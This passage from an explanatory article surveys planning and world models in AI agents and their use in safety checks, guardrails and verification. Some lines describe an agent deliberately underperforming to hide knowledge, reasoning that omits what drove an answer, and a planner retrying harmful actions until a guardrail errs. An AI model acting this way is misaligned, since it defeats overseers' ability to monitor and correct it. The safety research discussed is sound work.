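A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also altered the plans. Each probe has a direction vector w for each possible answer, and adding it to the numbers g for a square,

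$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k,$$

pushes the network towards representing answer k there. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. They then added "never" to squares on the short path and the right direction to the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long path, compared with adding random vectors of similar size.

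| Layer altered | Agent's path | Random vectors | Box's path | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These were simple levels designed for the test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used hard ones in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but altering the plan changed the next push as intended in only 49% of cases. Alterations were less likely to work when the intended push would obviously get a box stuck. When the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually went back to a better plan. The agent also sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster while it was circling.

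*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the network stores its plan in a form people can read directly. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Changing the agent-movement channels redirected the agent in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the earlier probe. The probes had also relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

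The connections between these channels contain part of a world model. They extend a route by shifting activity one square in the direction of a push. Walls send negative values back along a bad route, which erases it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The 2024 study had found little sign of this kind of choice between plans, so a failure to find planning isn't good evidence that it is absent.

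This work also provides rare evidence of why an agent prefers one plan to another. Training penalised the agent for every step, yet the channels don't represent the length of a route. The network favours short routes because they are the first to connect the box to the target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. Someone who saw only the chosen plans would probably have concluded that the agent was counting steps.

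DRC has only 1.29 million parameters, and its layout mirrors the board. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan this way.

### Chess moves and rhymes

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a 109-million-parameter network from the chess program Leela. Like MuZero's policy network, it normally guides a tree search, but the researchers removed the search and let the network choose moves in a single pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't.

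The chess network Leela keeps separate internal numbers for each square of the board. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered position with a different best move, then copied one square's numbers from the altered position into the original. The effect was unusually large for the square where Leela's second move, after the opponent's reply, would land. Replacing that square's numbers in one middle layer lowered the odds of the correct first move by a factor of 6.6 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. A probe could also identify the second move with 92% accuracy.

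The researchers picked puzzles that require looking ahead and followed only the best line of play, so they don't claim to have found a full search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network considers several lines and looks up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned habits can override Leela's look-ahead, so Leela may not follow a plan that researchers decode. If MuZero's policy network looks ahead in a similar way, MuZero's search tree doesn't show all of its planning.

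A language model can also plan, although it writes one word at a time. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model started the second line, internal features that the researchers had linked to "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". None of this planning is visible in the text until the rhyme appears. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt studied, whereas their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to every level.

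### A theorem about capable agents

Richens and colleagues argue that some kind of world model is unavoidable. They prove that anyone can reconstruct a model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
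- The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- It accepts goals made of up to n steps in order, including goals of the form "do this or that".
- On every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reconstructed probability P̂ satisfies

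$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose someone asks the delivery robot, before 20 trips over the ramp, to choose between the goals of crossing safely at most k times and crossing safely more than k times. The robot signals its choice with its first action. If each trip has a 90% chance of success, a perfect agent picks "more than k" up to k = 17 and "at most k" from k = 18. The switch at 18 out of 20 gives an estimate of 90% without anyone examining the robot's internals.

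For an agent with δ = 0.1, the error in this probability is at most 14 percentage points when n is 11 and 4.5 points when n is 101. So an agent that handles longer goals must encode a more accurate model.

The exception is an agent that pursues only immediate results. To reach a state in one step, it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, and that can be the same action whether it works 60% or 95% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that useful bounds on these probabilities can't be worked out from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect.

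The method was also tested in a small random environment with 20 states. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's last assumption, but the reconstructed model was still accurate on average.

### How far the theorem reaches

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. They also suggest that developers could extract world models from capable agents and use them for safety. The first conclusion is about the information contained in an agent's choices. A giant table of correct choices would satisfy their theorem without predicting anything, and they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) likewise measures what an optimal policy reveals about the world and doesn't examine how the agent works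 internally.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two assumptions, so the agent may act randomly and see only part of the state. Cifuentes also points out that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent can wander at random until it happens to reach the ramp often enough. It only has to get the first choice between the two bets right. Success at these goals is therefore weak evidence of planning in the ordinary sense.

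The assumption of competence on every goal is the least realistic. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal will exceed any fixed failure rate on some long enough goal. They propose certifying the agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, such as the checkout step on a shopping site, and ignoring the rest. Their procedure takes the true probability of that transition as an input, so it can confirm that an agent knows something developers already know, but it can't extract knowledge they lack. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) instead relaxes the assumption by requiring good performance only on average over a set of test goals.

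All these methods must give the agent many artificial goals and assume it will pursue them, but an agent that wanted to hide its knowledge could choose badly on purpose. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that get no explicit description of their task and must keep any world model in memory.

Two further limits matter for safety. The reconstruction can miss rare events. For an accident with a probability of 0.1%, the error bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability. The reconstruction is also only a model of the environment, so it doesn't show what the agent will try to do. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics problems contain nothing for a world model to learn, so the reconstructed model for them would be almost empty.

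### Reading a model's written reasoning

R1's reasoning is more direct evidence of planning, since the model tries out approaches in the text it writes. But the rhyme experiment shows that a model can plan words well before it writes them, and the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determined its answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. R1 mentioned the hint in its reasoning 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Reinforcement learning that made a model use hints more often didn't make it mention them more. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may differ for current ones.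 The experiment also covers only one kind of omission. Reasoning that leaves out a hint may still reveal a long plan that the model has to work through in writing.

An agent's explicit predictions can be mostly wrong while its actions work, as with the model that Che and colleagues more recently trained on mismatched observations.

### Training a model to predict before it acts

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent's predictions both explicit and accurate. Before each action, their 2-billion-parameter model outputs a prediction of what will happen and an estimate of how likely its plan is to succeed.

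When the researchers taught this format only at the end of training, the model learned to write plausible forecasts with little connection to what followed. They therefore added an earlier stage. Another language model read recorded sessions, summarised what happened after a given point and estimated the chance of success, and the researchers inserted these notes before the next action. The model trained on 200 billion tokens of such sessions. It then learned the format and went through reinforcement learning with two extra rewards. One is for naming keywords that later turn up in the session. The other scores the stated confidence q:

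$$R=I-(q-I)^2$$

where I is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 90% confident and wrong gets −0.81, while one that is 30% confident and wrong gets −0.09. If the model can't change its chance of success, it does best on average by stating that chance truthfully.

The table shows average scores on seven search tests and single-try accuracy on three years of the AIME mathematics competition. All four versions were trained with reinforcement learning.

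| Training | Search | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No written predictions | 46.1 | 28.0 |
| Prediction format only | 47.0 | 28.0 |
| Early prediction training and format | 49.1 | 28.4 |
| The same, with rewards for good predictions | 50.6 | 29.5 |

The gain is clearer in search, where the model has to predict what a database will return, than in mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the format alone lowered the search score from 38.2 to 37.4, but after it, the format helped slightly. Results can therefore be better even when the forecasts that accompany them are not well grounded.

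A calibrated confidence figure would help someone overseeing the agent, because a sudden drop could prompt them to step in. The keyword reward is a weaker guarantee, since a model might earn it with vague words that would fit almost any session. The method also rewards actions that follow a high stated confidence, so it depends on that confidence staying calibrated.

Better scores don't show that the written forecast guides the action. Developers could test this by editing the forecast before the model acts, as Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's plan. If they change the forecast to predict that a search will fail and the model runs the same search anyway, the forecast probably had little effect on its choice.

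## Using a world model to keep an agent safe

When a world model predicts that an action will do harm, the agent can choose not to take it. Developers can use these predictions during training, so that the agent makes its worst mistakes in simulation, or after training, to check each action before the agent takes it. Some researchers want to base safety on a world model that pursues no goals.

### A limit on predicted harm

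In the delivery robot's reward, a fall counts as −20, and someone had to choose that number. Constrained planning keeps harm out of the reward. The agent gets a separate cost for each harmful event and looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;J^{R}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^{C}(\pi)\le b$$

Here J^R is the expected total reward, J^C is the expected total cost and b is the limit.

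Suppose falls no longer lower the reward but are counted separately, with a limit of 0.05 per trip on average. The ramp then earns 9 per trip on average, with 0.1 falls, and the long route earns 8 with none. The best policy takes the ramp on half of its trips and earns 8.5 on average. It stays within the limit, but the robot still falls about once in twenty trips. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that common methods of this kind don't guarantee that any single run is safe, and that estimation errors can push even the average over the limit.

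Many of these methods replace the limit b with a penalty weighted by λ and maximise J^R − λ(J^C − b). They raise λ when J^C is above b and lower it when J^C is below b. For the robot, λ settles at 10 per fall, which makes the two routes equally good.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added a cost predictor to DreamerV3. One version of the agent plans before every action. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and predicts the reward and cost of each. If too few sequences stay under the cost limit, it keeps those with the lowest cost. Otherwise it keeps the highest-reward sequences among those under the limit. It then samples again around the sequences it kept, much as V-JEPA 2 does. Another version trains a policy in imagination with a penalty on predicted cost, so it doesn't need to plan when it acts.

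On five simulated navigation tasks, the version trained in imagination earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safety-minded agent with a world model, at 94.3% less cost. Huang and colleagues also compared it with the original DreamerV3 on two driving tasks:

| Task | Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |
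| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |

The cost in Car-Racing is the number of steps on which a wheel skids. DreamerV3 is not penalized for skidding, so the table mainly shows how much reward the agent gives up for safety, which is about 2% in Car-Racing and 21% in FormulaOne.

For tasks with camera images, the researchers set the limit at 2 instead of 0. The cost predictor gives a small positive number even for a safe state, so with a limit of 0 the planner might reject every plan.

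A newer system, *SafeDojo* (2026), trains a robot arm's policy inside a video world model. One network estimates from the predicted frames whether the task is succeeding, and another predicts the chance that the arm will touch an obstacle. Training uses GRPO, but subtracts each attempt's collision-risk advantage, multiplied by a penalty weight, from its reward advantage. The table shows how often the arm finished a simulated task without a collision.

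| Training | Familiar obstacle layouts | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39.00% | 43.38% |
| Cost limit, no world model (SafeVLA) | 45.00% | 49.50% |
| World model, no cost limit (WMPO) | 44.88% | 46.12% |
| SafeDojo | 53.25% | 49.62% |

SafeDojo's lead almost disappears on layouts it did not train on. Even on familiar layouts, about one in six of its successful runs touched an obstacle. In one task, the predicted cost was 0.101, well under the limit of 0.2, but the paper notes that this doesn't show that the arm met the limit outside the model. On a real arm, SafeDojo safely completed 70% of its attempts at five tasks, the best result of the methods compared, though there were few trials.

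### The accidents a model has to learn from

SafeDreamer makes some of its mistakes outside its world model. It keeps collecting experience in its environment, and its cost predictor learns from the collisions that happen there. These environments are all simulators, so the collisions did no damage. SafeDojo learns from a fixed set of recordings, but these include 750 simulated collisions for each group of four tasks. For the real arm, it needed only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

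*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model of a small car that was trained without recordings of the car entering one of two forbidden areas. When the model simulated the car driving into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot.

They were building a safety filter, which lets a robot's usual policy act until the world model predicts trouble and then takes over. The filter computes

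$$V(z_t)=\min\left\{\ell(z_t),\;\max_{a}V(z_{t+1})\right\}$$

where ℓ is a learned score for the latent state z, negative if the state is a failure. V is therefore the score of the worst moment ahead, assuming the robot does its best to stay safe from now on. A single predicted crash makes V negative however well everything else goes, whereas an average cost can hide it.

To deal with accidents missing from the data, Seo and colleagues also count a prediction as a failure when an ensemble of models disagrees about it too much. They tested this in simulation on a robot that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. These are the results from 1,000 starting positions:

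| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Learned from failures, ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Learned from successes only, avoids uncertainty | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Learned from both, avoids uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Recordings of failures and caution about the unfamiliar work best together, although much of the last improvement comes from attempts that the robot never finished. For a version with a real robot and a Jenga tower, the researchers recorded 720 attempts, 90 of which went wrong. Failures like these can be collected because a fallen tower is easy to rebuild, but nobody can collect 90 real examples of a delivery robot knocking someone down the stairs. For such accidents, the remaining options are simulators or caution.

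### Previewing a click

An agent on a website can also do things that are hard to undo, such as placing an order. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, designed WebDreamer to predict in words what such actions would do before the agent takes them. It first drops irrelevant actions, then scores each predicted result 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track and 0 if the action would be wrong. The agent takes the action with the highest average score over several predictions.

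Gu and colleagues compared this with an agent that acts without predicting and with a tree search that actually clicks through the pages. All the agents in the table used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Copied websites | Real websites, Online-Mind2Web | Real websites, Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Tree search with real clicks | 26.2% | – | – |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |

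Tree search did slightly better than WebDreamer on the copied sites but took four to five times as long. It has no results for real sites because it has to reset the site after each attempt. Scoring the proposed actions directly, without predictions, removed most of WebDreamer's gain. The gain also shrank when WebDreamer looked two or three steps ahead, because the model generated further actions that weren't available on the predicted page.

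These tests measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. WebDreamer's score measures only progress toward completing the task, so an action that completes the task but also publishes the user's address could still get the full score of 1. A safety check would need a separate score for harm, like the cost in constrained planning.

### Looking things up before predicting

A model can't predict from a web page alone what deleting a customer record would do, because the effect may depend on thousands of other records. A company may also be unable to copy its whole database for a test. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) lets the world model query the real system through read-only tools. When the agent considers an action, the world model looks up the data it needs, runs small programs on the results and predicts the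 system's reply. The agent can try out many alternative plans at once without altering the live data.

The model can use what it has read to choose what to read next. For example, a customer record may name an account, the account may point to a policy, and the policy may contain an exception that decides the outcome. If each of three lookups leads to one of ten places, this method needs at most four reads. Li and colleagues prove that a method that must choose all its reads in advance needs nearly 900 reads to be right 90% of the time, provided the answer is too long to guess.

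The method was tested on customer service, everyday apps and office work. It beat Simia, which predicts replies from a fixed prompt, by 40.07 percentage points on average, and a trained world model by 12.36 points where the two could be compared. With 16 simulated attempts per task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate on the hardest app tasks was 63.57%, compared with 8.53% for Simia. On office tasks involving three applications, it was only 23.21%, compared with 16.07% for Simia.

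Reading the database prevents many wrong guesses about its contents, but it doesn't help predict consequences that the database doesn't record, such as how a customer will react to a message.

### A check is only as good as its prediction

A check that relies on a world model approves a harmful action whenever the model fails to predict the harm. If the delivery robot's model puts the risk on the ramp at 2%, a check that uses the same model will approve the ramp because of the same low estimate that led the planner to choose it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that a model's value as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates. The paper adds that a model can keep everything it needs to predict reward and still lose a fact that matters for safety. A latent state trained like MuZero's could have this fault if harm doesn't affect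 the reward.

Using several models doesn't always reveal the error. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a simulated car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The models in Seo and colleagues' filter kept agreeing on the wrong prediction until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with later sensor readings. As the errors grow, it checks a wider range of states around the next prediction and scores the action by the worst of them. With this filter, the car steered away in time.

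They also tested their filter on a real robot arm that tips a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the filter rescued about twice as many failing attempts as the best alternative. But the filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it can't prevent an accident if the accident itself is the first error.

People can also cause errors on purpose: Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, found that attackers can make such predictions fail.

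### Guaranteed Safe AI

Airlines and nuclear regulators ask for more than a check that usually works. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose holding powerful AI to a similar standard. David Dalrymple was then at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. A system in their sense has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect everything relevant to safety. People may write it or a machine may learn it, and it has to state its own uncertainty.
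- The specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Where a full proof is out of reach, it gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Suppose engineers know only that the robot falls on the ramp between 5% and 15% of the time, and the specification allows one fall per 100 trips. The verifier has to assume 15%, so it can approve a robot that takes the ramp on at most one trip in 15. The guarantee holds for every risk in the range. If ice raises the risk to 40%, the proof is still mathematically valid, but a robot that takes the ramp once in 15 trips will fall on about 2.7% of its trips.

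Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't guarantee that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even that estimate is optimistic, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing the test. The result may also stop applying if other drivers begin to behave differently around self-driving cars.

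### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that proposal, is also the lead author of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail for another AI, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

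Keeping several theories matters for this estimate:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a)=\sum_{i}P(\text{theory}_i)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a,\text{theory}_i)$$

Suppose an agent tries to delete an old folder. There is a 90% chance that the folder is unused, in which case the risk of harm is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that the billing program still reads it, in which case the risk is 50%. The overall risk is about 5.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the deletion. If the predictor had considered only the more likely case, it would have estimated the risk at 0.1%, and the guardrail would have allowed the deletion.

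Bengio and colleagues also want to prevent the predictor from acquiring goals. They would give it a training objective that doesn't depend on the predictor's effects on the real world, and ask it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. Otherwise its forecast of an election could come true because it influenced the result. They expect more computation to make the system safer, because their training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it.

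Dalrymple and colleagues call their work a position paper, and Bengio and colleagues call theirs a research plan, so both rely mainly on argument.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee is possible even when the world is too complicated to model precisely, provided the model errs on the side of caution, as with the 15% figure for the ramp. But caution can make a system useless. In Cao and Bansal's tests with a simulated arm, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures when conditions changed, though it often stalled because it treated so many situations as unfamiliar.

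Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the range their filter allows for, assuming that conditions resemble those used for calibration. They state that this does not formally guarantee safety, even for a robot arm working with a dustpan and a tomato. Guarantees seem more realistic for closed systems whose rules people already know than for an agent that deals with the public.

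### Defining harm

A proof also needs a definition of harm. SafeDojo counts any contact with an obstacle equally, whether the agent brushes a cushion or smashes a vase. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise, and suggest writing definitions for particular settings or using several specifications at once. Regulators already handle aircraft this way, without a general theory of harm, but the approach works less well for an assistant that might be asked to do anything.

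Bengio and colleagues think it may be impossible to write down the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. Their guardrail would instead estimate the probability of various harms. This avoids the need for a complete formal definition, but people then have to trust the system's understanding of the word "harm", which is harder to verify than a rule about contact.

### Adding a planner

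A predictor without goals can still become part of an agent. V-JEPA 2's world model only predicts the results of actions, but a program can use it to control a robot by sampling 800 actions and picking the one whose predicted result is closest to a photograph of the goal. Someone could use a Scientist AI in the same way, by asking which of many actions is most likely to make them rich.

The precautions that Bengio and colleagues describe are meant to stop goals from emerging inside the predictor, but they don't stop someone from connecting the predictor to a separate planner to make an agent. A careful owner can reduce the risk by inspecting the search, which runs in an ordinary program, restricting who may send questions and how many, and using the predictor to screen every action the planner chooses. But Bengio and colleagues warn that some people may deploy dangerous agents deliberately,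 and Dalrymple and colleagues say that technical solutions are not enough unless everyone adopts them.

Screening is more likely to let a harmful action through if the planner can keep trying. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. A planner that submits 1,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The owner can reduce this risk by stopping the agent after a few refusals so that a person can check what it was trying to do.
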